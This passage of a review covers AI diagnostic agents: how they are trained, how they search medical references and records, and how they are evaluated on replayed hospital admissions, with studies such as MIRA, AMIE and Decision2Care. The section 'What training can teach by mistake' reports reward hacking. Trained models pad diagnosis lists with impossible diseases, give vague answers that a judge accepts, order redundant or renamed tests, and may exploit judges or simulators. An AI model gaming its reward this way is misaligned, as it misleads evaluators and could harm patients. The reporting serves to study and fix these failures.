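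Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting 32,681 examples raised its accuracy from 51% to 74% on MedR-Bench, an existing set of cases, and from 46% to 69% on 300 rare-disease cases. Baichuan-M3, one of its teacher models, scored 69% and 66%, and GPT-5.4 scored 81% and 82%. A clinician who didn't know which model had ordered the tests reviewed 100 of the rare-disease cases and judged 18.4% of the trained model's tests redundant, down from 49.1% before training. The share of tests judged safe hardly changed, at about 89%. One clinician's judgment is weak evidence for either figure, but the drop in redundant tests is large.

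A later version of the paper adds reinforcement learning. A 27-billion-parameter model initially scored 46% on MedR-Bench, then 55% after imitation and 77% after imitation and reinforcement learning. The reward included a bonus for ordering tests that appear in the case report, but only if the model's next diagnosis was no further from the correct one than its previous diagnosis. Adding this condition to a plain bonus for matching the report reduced the share of tests that made the model's diagnosis worse from 15.2% to 4.6%.

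On 100 rare-disease cases, this model was right 70% of the time and averaged $1,011 per case over 4.1 turns, with at most one test per turn. The untrained version was right 46% of the time and averaged $841 over 3.0 turns, so each extra correct diagnosis cost about $700. OpenAI's o3-mini was right 62% of the time at $1,162 per case. These dollar figures are not comparable with CDPR's. Both papers used US government fee schedules, but the average test costs about $244 in one and $17 in the other, a gap too large for case difficulty to explain easily.

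Shen and colleagues use the recorded diagnosis to grade each possible test in hindsight. Their system has a planner that chooses the next test and a diagnoser that estimates the probability of each disease and decides when to stop. They train the diagnoser on complete records and then freeze it. During the planner's training, the software uses each available test's recorded result to calculate how much it would raise the diagnoser's probability for the true disease. If that probability is 40%, and imaging would raise it to 80%, blood tests to 50% and a physical examination not at all, the planner learns to choose them about 47%, 29% and 24% of the time at a typical setting. A test may help in one case by chance, but over many patients the planner learns which tests tend to help. In use, the planner receives only the results of tests it has already chosen.

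Their data cover 2,400 hospital patients, each with one of four abdominal diseases. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on the cases set aside for testing.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| ReAct, an agent guided by prompts | 74.9% |
| LA-CDM, an earlier agent trained by reinforcement learning | 81.3% |
| Trained diagnoser, random choice of tests | 84.8% |
| Trained diagnoser and trained planner | 93.4% |
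| Trained diagnoser given every result | 94.2% |

The random planner beat both earlier agents, so the diagnoser accounts for much of the success. The trained planner added 8.6 points and came close to the score achieved with full information. It also stopped after one step more often than the random planner and needed all three steps less often. But the steps are very coarse. The planner can choose only physical examination, laboratory tests or imaging, and a single choice of imaging can cover anything from an X-ray to an MRI. Stopping early is also much safer when the patient is already known to have one of four diseases than it would be in an emergency department.

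### What training can teach by mistake

Training reinforces whatever raises a model's reward, whether or not it helps patients. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 959 pathology cases, using a larger language model to judge whether its list of diagnoses contained the right one. The trained model began adding rare diseases to the list in every case, including some that were impossible for the patient's sex. It also gave diagnoses vague enough to match many diseases, and the judge accepted them.

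Hua and colleagues added a penalty for diagnoses that contradict the facts of the case. To catch vague answers, they gave no reward to an answer that matched most of the diagnoses the original case reports had considered and ruled out, even if it also matched the correct one. Vagueness matters for testing too, because they found that models with long lists of possible diagnoses often request redundant tests to check each one.

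Hsu and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they gave partial credit for near misses. Their model ordered tests that had similar names to the useful ones but served a different purpose, or settled on a wrong diagnosis in the right organ system. It sometimes repeated a test under another name. Without a small bonus for varied behaviour, it also tended to order the same common test panels for every patient. The researchers caught these problems during development, but a team that looked only at the reward could easily have missed them.

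CDPR's training and final evaluation used the same judge, GPT-5.4, so if the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, its reported accuracy would also rise. Nobody has shown that this happened. Hua and colleagues reduced this risk by scoring their final model with three language models that had not judged it in training, and by having a human expert score 50 cases.

Agents might learn to exploit a simulator's test results, but this is so far only a concern. DiagGym is given the diagnosis when it generates a result, as is SDBench's Gatekeeper. The physicians who reviewed DiagGym checked that its results were coherent, but not that false positives and false negatives occurred at realistic rates. An agent could therefore learn to rely on a test that is more accurate in DiagGym than in a laboratory. DiagAgent-14B scored 62.7% with DiagGym's results but 41.3% in Peng and colleagues' evaluation,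 which used recorded results. The drop is consistent with this concern, but the second evaluation also used a different judge and had no results for tests missing from the records.

Training could also pass on doctors' habit of ordering too many tests. DiagAgent's training rewards it for matching the tests in a patient's record, after DeepSeek-V3 has removed routine ones that seem non-essential. The overall reward doesn't include test prices, and the small bonus for finishing within 12 turns is no larger for finishing sooner. When Qiu and colleagues added the test-matching reward to a 7-billion-parameter version, the average encounter grew from 4.5 to 5.5 turns, but accuracy rose by only about one point. The test-matching reward clearly made the agent order more like the recorded doctors. Whether it copied unnecessary tests is unknown, because nobody judged which recorded tests the patients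 had needed. CDPR's penalty for requesting tests outside the record also pushes a model towards past practice, even where a different test would have been better.

Most of these rewards don't account for harm to the patient. In CDPR's price list, a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis costs $29.73 and a set of blood-clotting tests $18, and the scan's radiation adds nothing to the penalty. None of these studies measured whether such a reward leads to more injuries, though the clinician's ratings of MedAction showed no loss of safety. In one case published by Qiu and colleagues, the patient was unstable from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo growing outside the womb causes internal bleeding. DiagAgent ordered the right tests and quickly made the diagnosis, but never called for resuscitation or alerted a surgical team. Its reward didn't cover those steps, and Qiu and colleagues point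 out that they had trained it only to diagnose.

Designers can add such duties to the reward. *GPAgentBench-2K* has a separate safety penalty for errors such as treating a patient who should have been referred to a specialist. To penalize radiation exposure or biopsy complications in the same way, designers would have to decide how much of each is worth accepting for one more correct diagnosis.

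## Looking things up in medical references and patient records

An agent can search the patient's record for earlier results, medicines and notes, and sometimes the easiest way to avoid a test is to find that someone has already run it. It can also search guidelines, research papers and drug references for general medical knowledge. In both cases the agent has to decide whether to search, what to search for, which result to trust and whether to search again.

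### Finding an earlier result

In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman is tired and gaining weight, and the agent puts her chance of an underactive thyroid at 20%. The usual next step is a blood test for TSH, a hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The agent searches her record for "TSH" and finds nothing, then tries "thyroid function" and finds a normal three-week-old result from another clinic. If the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, that result lowers her chance of disease to 1.3%. The agent skips the test and asks about her sleep.

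Now suppose the normal result is two years old. Her medication list shows that a year ago she started lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, and a drug reference lists an underactive thyroid among lithium's side effects. Because the result predates the drug, it is weak evidence about her thyroid now, and the agent should order the test.

The three-week-old result could also belong to another patient with the same name, in which case her chance of disease is still 20%. If the other patient's result would probably be normal too, a 5% chance of such a mix-up would raise the post-test probability from 1.3% to 2.4%. In her notes, "thyroid disease" may refer to her mother, and because doctors often copy old notes into new ones, one mistake can appear ten times and look well supported. Before cancelling a test, an agent should find the laboratory's original report and check the name, date of birth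 and sample date.

Privacy rules also limit what an agent can find. For example, US federal law gives addiction-treatment records extra protection, and an agent at one hospital may not have access to another's files. An empty search may mean that the agent can't access the result, and the software needs to make that clear to the agent. Queries to outside services should leave out anything that could identify the patient.

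Most of the retrieval experiments below involve medical references, although one agent, MIRA, works inside a simulated hospital record system. None of the experiments measured how many repeat tests a record search prevents.

### Searching once

The standard way to give a model reference material is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and adds those passages to the model's prompt. The basic version retrieves passages once, before the model answers.

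The most thorough expert evaluation of retrieval-augmented generation in medicine found that it often made answers slightly worse. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts check the answers of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B to 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of US medical exams. The software retrieved 16 passages per question. Only 22% of the passages supported any of the facts needed for a correct answer, and for 31% of the questions, none did. Together, the passages covered about a third of the needed facts.

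Of the passages retrieved for the exam-style questions, 15% were relevant, compared with 28% for the patients' questions. Kim and colleagues think the long histories in the exam-style questions make retrieval harder. If they are right, a diagnostic agent that searches with its whole case file may have the same problem.

The models also used the passages poorly. On average, GPT-4o cited 1.8 of the 3.5 relevant passages available, along with 2.6 irrelevant ones. Without retrieval, 68% of its answers had no factual error, and that share was 6 points lower with retrieval.

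Citations made these answers look better supported than they were. When GPT-4o cited an irrelevant passage, its statement was still correct 95% of the time, against 97% when the passage was relevant, so the model could often state the fact correctly without the source, and the citation did little to confirm it. Some of these passages may have supported minor points, because the experts judged relevance only against the essential facts. Llama's citations were much less reliable. It supplied 38% of them from memory, and the experts could not verify 77% of those, many of which had invented titles or authors.

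Two changes together raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.4 and 6.6 points on two difficult exam sets, but didn't help on three sets where it already scored well. The first was a filter, trained on the experts' judgments, that discarded irrelevant passages. The second used the model's first answer as a new search query, which seems risky for diagnosis because the search starts from the wrong disease if the first answer is wrong.

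### Searching again

A single search works badly when one answer determines the next question. To recommend a treatment from a list of symptoms, for instance, a system must first work out the disease and then look up how to treat it. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced i-MedRAG, an early iterative system for such questions. The model writes several queries, answers each one using retrieved passages, and reads those answers before writing the next queries. After a set number of rounds, it answers the original question.

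The table shows accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MedQA consists mainly of patient cases that take several steps of reasoning, and MMLU-Med has simpler questions.

| Model and question set | No search | One search | i-MedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MedQA | 65.0% | 66.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 64.7% | 66.5% | 73.6% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU-Med | 72.9% | 75.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Med | 77.2% | 78.1% | 78.4% |

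Follow-up searches helped more than the first search on the patient cases, but they barely helped on the simpler questions, where accuracy levelled off or fell after one or two rounds. Ideally, an agent would judge for itself when another search is worthwhile, but i-MedRAG uses a number of rounds set in advance.

### Training an agent to search

Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to search and what to search for. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) used it to train Deep-DxSearch in *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*. At each step, the model can reason, look up a disease's typical features, search medical literature, find past patients with similar symptoms, or give a diagnosis. Its reward depends on the final diagnosis, on whether its searches found useful evidence, and on whether it varied its approach.

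Deep-DxSearch's first-choice diagnosis was right in 42.2% of common-disease cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-4o alone and 24.0% for GPT-4o with the same reference collection. On rare diseases, it scored 52.5% and GPT-4o alone scored 29.4%. Learning to use the references appears to have helped much more than access to them, though part of the gap may arise because Deep-DxSearch, unlike GPT-4o, had trained on cases from the same datasets. On two datasets reserved for testing, its lead over the best rival system was much smaller, at 5.8 and 1.2 points.

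The search rewards appear to have helped. During training, the share of cases in which the 20 most similar past patients included one with the correct disease rose from 26% to 60%. Removing the reward for finding evidence lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on common diseases and 10.9 on rare ones. Past patients' records were the most useful of the three reference sources. The agent can use them to identify diseases a patient might have, but not to check whether that patient has already had a scan, because the records belong to other people. Patient data also carries privacy restrictions, which prevented the researchers from testing GPT-4o on one hospital's cases.

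In a further test, three physicians diagnosed 150 cases. They were right 45.6% of the time unaided, 60.9% with help from the model DeepSeek-R1 and 69.1% with Deep-DxSearch. They rated Deep-DxSearch's reasoning as more transparent than DeepSeek-R1's. But they gave Deep-DxSearch 2 out of 5 for time efficiency and DeepSeek-R1 4 out of 5, because they had to read the evidence Deep-DxSearch retrieved. The results are good evidence that trained searching improves diagnosis. But all of these cases came with the patient's findings already written up, so the results don't show whether trained searching leads an agent to order better tests.

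### AMIE and clinical guidelines

Google's AMIE study comes closer to that question. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, gave AMIE a second agent that plans care while the first talks to the patient. The planning agent can search 627 guideline documents from two British sources, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and BMJ Best Practice. It works in four steps:

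1. It writes up to five search queries about the patient.
2. Software compares the queries with the guidelines' titles and summaries and loads the best matches in full, about six documents on average.
3. Meanwhile, the agent drafts four plans without the guidelines.
4. It reads the guidelines and merges the drafts into one plan, with citations.

Loading whole documents keeps a recommendation together with any exceptions that appear a page later. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, the supplement to the final paper, reports that in a trial on 20 separate scenarios, the search found more than 90% of the guidelines the scenarios' writers had listed as relevant. A full run took about 80 seconds.

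The supplement includes AMIE's plan for an invented patient with an undiagnosed phaeochromocytoma, a tumour that releases adrenaline-like hormones. AMIE cited BMJ Best Practice and planned to ask about pallor and dizziness on standing, order blood and urine tests for the hormones' by-products, and consider a scan only if those tests suggested a tumour. The lookup affected the next question and the order of the tests. The plan left out genetic testing, which the researchers say could have been appropriate.

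The main study compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors from Canada and India on 100 scenarios, each with three visits. Actors played each patient twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a doctor. The doctors could search the same guidelines as AMIE, and specialists rated the plans without knowing who had written them. The table shows the share of favourable ratings at the second visit, as reported in the 2025 preprint.

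| Specialists' rating at the second visit | AMIE | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations precise enough | 99% | 84% |
| Investigations in line with guidelines | 89% | 78% |
| No inappropriate investigations | 79% | 83% |
| Treatments appropriate | 85% | 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 90% | 70% |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 91% | 76% |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one for inappropriate investigations. AMIE specified its tests more precisely and followed the guidelines more closely than the doctors, but about a fifth of its plans still included a test that the specialists thought inappropriate. *Nature* published the final paper in June 2026, with some different figures. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that specialists judged 95% of AMIE's first-visit plans appropriate overall, compared with 72% of the doctors'.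 The preprint had 88% and 74%.

The design favoured a system that follows guidelines, because the researchers built each scenario around a pair of them. Real patients fit guidelines less neatly. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona National Supercomputing Centre questioned whether following guidelines so closely would be an advantage in practice. In the same article, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that in AMIE's earlier study with real patients, doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. The scenarios also involved little record searching, which takes up much of a doctor's day. Google has since begun a nationwide study of AI in real-world virtual care, according to Schaekermann's *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*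 (2026).

AMIE's two-agent system ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now very old, and newer models seem to need that system less. The researchers reran the scenarios with simulated patients and had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the results. When Gemini 2.5 Flash also played the doctor, it produced an appropriate plan at 95% of visits with a basic prompt and 94% with the full two-agent system. The grader may have favoured its own model's plans, and it didn't assess guideline use, so this comparison doesn't show that looking up guidelines is pointless.

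The same team's test of drug knowledge is more informative about when to search. On 300 questions based on US drug labels, providing the right label raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 48% to 69% but GPT-5's only from 72% to 76%. Gemini's gain is inflated because the researchers had picked questions that it got wrong without the label and right with it. Still, a strong model can answer many questions about common drugs without the label. There is a better reason to search for information that its training data doesn't contain, such as last month's changes or the patient's record. GPT-5 also got about a quarter of the questions wrong when given the label, so finding the right page doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

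### Outdated and conflicting guidance

Medical advice changes, and old versions stay online. For example, *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the 2025 European guideline on urothelial cancer, which mostly affects the bladder, dropped its recommendations for the drug sacituzumab govitecan after the US approval for that use was withdrawn. An agent that retrieves the previous edition would find outdated advice in a respectable source. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models had difficulty rejecting outdated recommendations even when they could endorse the current ones, and warned that retrieval may sometimes make this mistake more likely.

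Even when a model is given the new text, it may not apply it fully. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline changes, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the guideline that replaced it. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully applied only 77.9%. Typical errors included leaving out a condition on who should get a treatment or overstating how firmly the guideline recommends it. Many of these omissions were minor, and 91.6% of the model's answers were clinically correct. But a missing condition could easily lead an agent to order a test for a patient the guideline excludes.

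Two current guidelines can also disagree. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that diagnostic thresholds vary between countries and that models trained mostly on American text may default to American practice. Guidelines are even harder to apply to patients with several diseases, because advice written for one disease can be harmful in another. An agent should at least check a guideline's date, country and intended patients, and tell the clinician about any conflict it can't resolve.

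### Searches that only confirm the leading diagnosis

An agent that suspects lupus and searches for "lupus joint pain fatigue" will find plenty of pages linking the three. Searching for other causes of these symptoms, or for findings that would count against lupus, is more useful, and the same is true of questions to the patient.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how a user's wrong guess affects a model's searches. They used small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that models could not answer from memory, and compared searches that began with and without the guess. The guess lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points, and its searches found contrary evidence 41 points less often. Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable harm. GLM-5 lost 21 points of accuracy although its searches found contrary evidence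 as often as before, so the loss came from how it used the results.

These were not medical tasks, and a diagnostic agent may have a better reason for its first guess than these users did. But the results suggest that the same remedy won't work for every model. Telling the model to look for contrary evidence might help GPT-5.6 Sol, but GLM-5 had already found that evidence. In exploratory tests, some models became less accurate when instructions led them to open more of the contrary documents.

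Nine of the ten models were also detectably more likely to choose the wrong answer, by 8 to 66 points, when the search results put a document supporting it first, ahead of one supporting the right answer. When Xiao and Yu instead gave the models all the evidence in full, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The comparison is loose because the two tasks were not equally difficult, but it offers some support for AMIE's approach of reading several whole guidelines together.

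## Ordering tests in replayed hospital records

Researchers also build simulations from old hospital records. They take a past admission, hide everything that happened after the patient arrived, and have an agent work through the case. When the agent orders a test, the software returns the result from the record. These results come from real laboratories and radiologists, whereas SDBench's Gatekeeper makes up many of its findings. But if the agent orders a test that the patient's doctors never ran, it gets a reply such as "N/A" and has to carry on without the result.

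### What a missing result reveals

Whether a result exists can also be a clue, because doctors who had seen the patient chose tests based on what they suspected. In an invented example, an agent gives a breathless patient a 10% chance of a clot in the lungs and orders a CT scan of the chest. The hospital's doctors had scanned 90% of such patients who had a clot and 10% of those who did not. Of 1,000 similar patients, 90 with a clot and 90 without one have a scan on record. If the software returns a report, the chance of a clot is therefore 50% before the agent reads it. If the software returns "N/A", the chance falls to 1.2%.

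A language model may not make this inference unprompted, but one trained on replayed records could learn to. The inference would be useless in a clinic, where the laboratory runs whatever test the agent orders.

### An early failure

The first large experiment of this kind, *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024), replayed 2,400 admissions from MIMIC for four causes of abdominal pain: appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis and an inflamed gallbladder. The models started with the patient's history and had to request the examination, laboratory tests and imaging. They diagnosed less accurately than doctors, did not follow guidelines on which tests to order, and misinterpreted laboratory results. Their diagnoses also changed when they received the same information in a different order.

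Those models were all based on Llama 2, which is now old. Shen and colleagues have since trained a planner and a diagnoser for four abdominal diseases, and found that training made a large difference even to small models. Larger models also do well without special training, and MIRA is the best-documented example.

### How MIRA works

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) is an agent that works in a copy of a hospital's record system, with no connection to real patients. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) reports that MIRA diagnosed more accurately than doctors in simulations of real cases. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, which have both long since been replaced.

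The simulation uses 574 emergency admissions from MIMIC. Of these patients, 148 had appendicitis, 129 an inflamed gallbladder, 90 a clot in the lungs, 54 diverticulitis, 52 pancreatitis, 49 a urinary tract infection, 29 pneumonia and 23 pancreatic cancer. MIRA starts with the main complaint and questions a patient agent, a second language model given only the documented history of the current illness. It then retrieves the examination findings from the record and orders tests. For each test, the software returns the earliest result on file, so that the results reflect the patient's condition before treatment. Finally, MIRA orders treatment and admits the patient with a diagnosis.

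TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes a toolkit of eleven tools with more than 85,000 possible actions. This total makes choosing a test look harder than it is, because 85,257 of the options belong to a searchable catalogue of procedures, mainly treatments such as operations, according to the paper's supplement. For tests, MIRA chooses from 246 blood values, 28 urine values, 176 microbiology tests, and imaging of 16 types and 19 body regions. The test lists are still long, and nothing on them is marked as relevant to the patient.

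A physician compared the patient agent's answers to 622 questions with its answers to reworded versions and found them consistent 99.4% of the time. The agent never revealed the diagnosis in 933 conversations, although in 31 of them it mentioned earlier tests that a real patient would have known about.

### MIRA against doctors

Two groups of doctors worked through 311 of the cases with the same tools and patient agent. One group had four board-certified specialists, and the other had four residents and two specialists. The table shows each group's diagnostic accuracy, as reported by The Decoder, and the share of recorded blood values it requested, from the published peer-review file.

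| Who worked up the case | Correct diagnosis | Recorded blood values requested |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 87.8% | 51.1% |
| Four specialists | 78.1% | 28.3% |
| Four residents and two specialists | 71.1% | 34.6% |

(Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release, attributes the 78.1% to six physicians, but the case counts in the supplement fit the four specialists.)

MIRA was right and the specialists wrong in 48 cases, and the reverse happened in 18. The overall difference is clear, but it isn't significant for any single disease after correcting for eight comparisons. Both MIRA and the specialists had the most trouble with pneumonia and urinary tract infections.

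MIRA requested more blood values than the specialists, and a slightly larger share of its requests were for values that the hospital had never measured (a median of 13%, against 9%). But it ordered fewer scans outside the hospital's record than the specialists did in 130 cases, and more in only 22. It also missed some of the scans that the hospital had done. The specialists requested more of the recorded imaging than MIRA in 45 cases, and less in 22.

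So MIRA's higher accuracy did not depend on ordering more scans. Other models may order scans more freely. In a 2025 study of 100 admissions, an older Claude model ordered 1.83 imaging studies per case, compared with 1.41 for clinicians. These counts don't show how many of the extra imaging studies would have helped.

### The reviewers' objections

*Nature* published the reviewers' reports on MIRA with the authors' replies. The system appears as AIDOC in most of this peer-review file, because the authors renamed it only after a reviewer pointed out that a radiology company already used that name.

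The first version of the paper included only the mixed group of six doctors, and three reviewers objected that residents were a weak benchmark. The authors replied that residents provide most front-line emergency care in Germany, which has no board certification in emergency medicine. They also recruited the four specialists, who had 7 to 11 years of experience, and this made the comparison much more convincing. It still used only one doctor per case in each group, and none of the ten was a certified emergency physician.

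Another objection was that the task suited software better than people. The doctors had to select blood values one at a time from a list of about 250, whereas a hospital's ordering system would offer standard panels with a single click. The researchers chose this design so that panels would not inflate the scores, but it probably accounts for part of the gap in blood tests, since a doctor who wants a blood count may tick only three of its ten values, while an agent can easily list them all.

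The scoring had a similar problem with medicines. In the first version, MIRA matched 94.6% of the drugs patients were already taking and the doctors matched 5.1%, largely because a doctor who wrote "continue home medications" got no credit. The authors later gave credit for such notes. They now describe the result as a measure of complete documentation and do not claim that MIRA had better clinical judgement.

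The most serious criticism concerned test volume. One reviewer wrote that an agent that gains accuracy by ordering more tests "is not necessarily intelligent — it is just expensive", and warned of incidental findings and harm from needless work-ups. The authors made three points in reply:

- The difference came to a median of seven recorded blood values per patient, out of about 36 on record.
- MIRA still requested only about half of the values that the hospital had measured.
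- The extra requests were for cheap blood tests, and MIRA did not order more imaging than the doctors.

The third point is a good answer, and the imaging data support it. The second is weaker because a hospital panel measures a dozen or more values whether or not the doctor wants them all, so 36 is a poor guide to how many the patient needed.

The same reviewer worried that the patient agent would describe symptoms too clearly, because its history came from a tidy summary written afterwards. The authors replied that MIRA's performance did not decline in an experiment where the patient agent was anxious, convinced of being healthy, or able to speak only German or French, among other variations. But in the supplement, accuracy on 80 cases was 94% with the ordinary patient agent and between 84% and 92% in the six variations. None of the drops was significant after correction for multiple comparisons,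 but accuracy fell in all six variations, and 80 cases are too few to rule out a real decline of several points.

### The dispute over "N/A"

A reviewer also criticised the simulation for returning "N/A" when the original doctors had not run a test. The reviewer suggested having a clinician act as the record system, supply realistic results for any request, and introduce delays and shortages. The authors declined because this would be a separate study and would be hard to repeat across hundreds of cases.

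They also argued that returning "N/A" was safer than having a model make up the missing result. Some of their patients took more than 25 drugs, and the model would have to account for how all of them affect each value. An error in one invented result could distort every later decision. They compared a missing result to a broken laboratory machine or an unavailable ultrasound, which doctors also have to work around.

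The first argument is a sound and fair criticism of SDBench and DiagGym. The comparison with a broken machine is less convincing, because a machine breaks down regardless of what is wrong with the patient. A test is missing from the record because a doctor thought it unnecessary or did not think of it, so "N/A" carries information that a breakdown does not.

Missing results also affected which patients the researchers could include. They required certain evidence for each disease, such as a chest image for pneumonia or a level of lipase (an enzyme that leaks from an inflamed pancreas) for pancreatitis. Two physicians reviewed 600 candidate cases and removed 26 that lacked such evidence, for instance because another hospital had taken the X-ray. The researchers also left out patients whose diagnosis emerged only days later. One peer reviewer thought this removed the ambiguity of real emergency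 work. The researchers replied that they had kept patients with vague complaints and excluded only those whom nobody could have diagnosed from first-day data. That is fair to both MIRA and the doctors, but it means that every case could be diagnosed from first-day data, so the experiment can't show what MIRA does when it should admit that the cause is still unknown.

The reviewers also asked whether GPT-4o might have seen the MIMIC records in training. The authors think this is unlikely, because researchers must be trained and sign an agreement to get access, but they accept that the results may be an upper bound.

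### A decision agent with fixed choices

MIRA's transcript shows every test it ordered, but the reasons it writes down may leave out the finding that actually mattered. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, tried to solve this with an agent that writes no text at all. Their team includes three of MIRA's developers. The agent, Decision2Care, normally runs on Jev, the model mentioned earlier that returns a probability for each option on a fixed list. A simple program called the controller turns the probabilities into actions:

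1. Jev reads the chart so far and gives a probability for each available action, such as examining the patient, ordering laboratory tests, ordering imaging or giving the diagnosis. The controller carries out the most probable one.
2. For laboratory tests, Jev first ranks groups of tests and then answers a yes-or-no question about specific tests within a group. The controller orders every test whose "yes" has a probability of at least 0.5.
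3. For imaging, Jev chooses a single study or the option that no more imaging is needed.
4. The software adds the recorded findings to the chart, and the cycle repeats until giving the diagnosis is the most probable action.
5. Jev selects the diagnosis by working down a standard tree of disease codes.

These rules prevent Decision2Care from inventing a test or requesting a batch of scans in one step. But the 0.5 cut-off is not a value-of-information calculation. It doesn't include a test's price or risk, so it works well only if Jev's answer already accounts for them.

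The researchers replayed 546 emergency admissions for 12 diseases, from the same Boston hospital as MIRA's cases. They compared Decision2Care with MIRA-v2, a version of MIRA that another team had adapted to run on a hospital's own servers.

| System | Correct | Median time per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 86.5% | 2.2 seconds | $0.002 |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 93 seconds | $0.04 |
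| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 92 seconds | $0.13 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 100 seconds | $0.15 |

Decision2Care was significantly less accurate than MIRA-v2 with either of the two stronger models. For a hospital, five percentage points of accuracy would matter far more than 15 cents or a minute and a half, since a blood test takes much longer than that to come back. Decision2Care's accuracy also varied widely by disease, which the averages don't show. It correctly diagnosed 99.9% of appendicitis cases, which made up more than a quarter of the patients, but only 46% of pneumonia cases. Some of its errors were close to the correct diagnosis. In most of the gallbladder inflammation cases it got wrong, it gave a code for gallstones without inflammation.

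In each run through the 546 cases, Decision2Care obtained about 303 CT reports and 146 ultrasound reports, or 0.55 and 0.27 per patient. These figures count only scans that the hospital had on record, so Decision2Care may have requested more. It also missed some basic tests. In the run that the researchers examined in detail, only 37 of the 52 patients with pancreatitis had a result for lipase or amylase, the standard blood tests for the disease, in their final chart.

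### Using the saved record

Decision2Care saves every question, the chart as it stood at that moment, the probability of each option and the rule that the controller applied, so a reviewer can see the options the agent nearly chose as well as the one it chose. In one case, a patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after an operation to remove the gallbladder. From the history alone, the agent put the probability of a clot in the lungs at 0.05 and that of an inflamed gallbladder at 0.89, even though the gallbladder had been removed. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after one of the chest. The agent could correct its mistake only because the patient's doctors had ordered a chest scan.

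Because a run takes seconds, the researchers could also remove a result and repeat the diagnosis. Removing CT reports lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points among the patients who had them, and removing lipase and amylase results lowered it by 54 points among the 37 pancreatitis patients who had those. Removing routine blood tests, the physical examination or vital signs changed accuracy by no more than 1.3 points. This suggests many of the extra blood values an agent like MIRA requests may add little to the diagnosis. They may still be worth having, since a doctor needs to check kidney function before prescribing some drugs.

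Removing a test's result and measuring how the diagnosis changes gives better evidence of the test's usefulness than agreement with past orders does. But if two tests provide the same information, each will seem unnecessary when researchers remove only one of them.

Decision2Care made 269 diagnoses with a confidence of at least 0.70, and 265 were right. In each of the four errors, confidence rose from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85 after a single imaging report. One of these patients had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but the agent diagnosed an inflamed gallbladder without ordering lipase, a cheap blood test. When the researchers added the lipase result from the hospital's record, the diagnosis stayed the same but the confidence dropped to 0.62, which would have sent the case to a clinician.

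Another of the four errors came from the replay itself. The CT scan was taken the day after the patient's gallbladder operation and showed bleeding in the abdomen. The agent diagnosed the bleeding, but the answer key listed the inflamed gallbladder that had led to the operation. The agent had in effect diagnosed a complication of an operation that had not yet happened in the simulation.

### What agreement with past orders can show

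Comparing an agent's orders with the record is a reasonable way to find gross failures, such as failing to order lipase for a patient who may have pancreatitis. It also shows whether the agent works broadly as doctors do. But the MIRA researchers call the recorded steps only "one of many potential valid trajectories". The records they used date from 2008 to 2019 and come from one teaching hospital, where some tests were routine and others depended on which scanner was free. An agent could copy that hospital's unnecessary tests and still score very well.

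MIRA's pancreatitis cases show that an agent can match the recorded imaging less well than specialists and still diagnose more accurately. The specialists did better than MIRA at selecting the imaging on record in ten cases, and MIRA did better in none. But only MIRA made the right diagnosis in eight cases, and only the specialists did in one. Doctors often scan these patients to look for gallstones or complications, so the missing scans may have mattered for treatment, but MIRA evidently could identify the disease without them.

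Scores that penalise tests outside the record have the opposite weakness, because an agent that orders a useful test the original doctors overlooked gets no result and loses points. The recorded diagnosis may also be wrong if the doctors never ran the test that would have revealed the disease. The MIRA team had a physician check the diagnoses in 90 cases, and the physician agreed with all of them. This is reassuring about mistakes in interpretation, but the physician saw only the recorded results and could not have found a disease that only a missing test would reveal.

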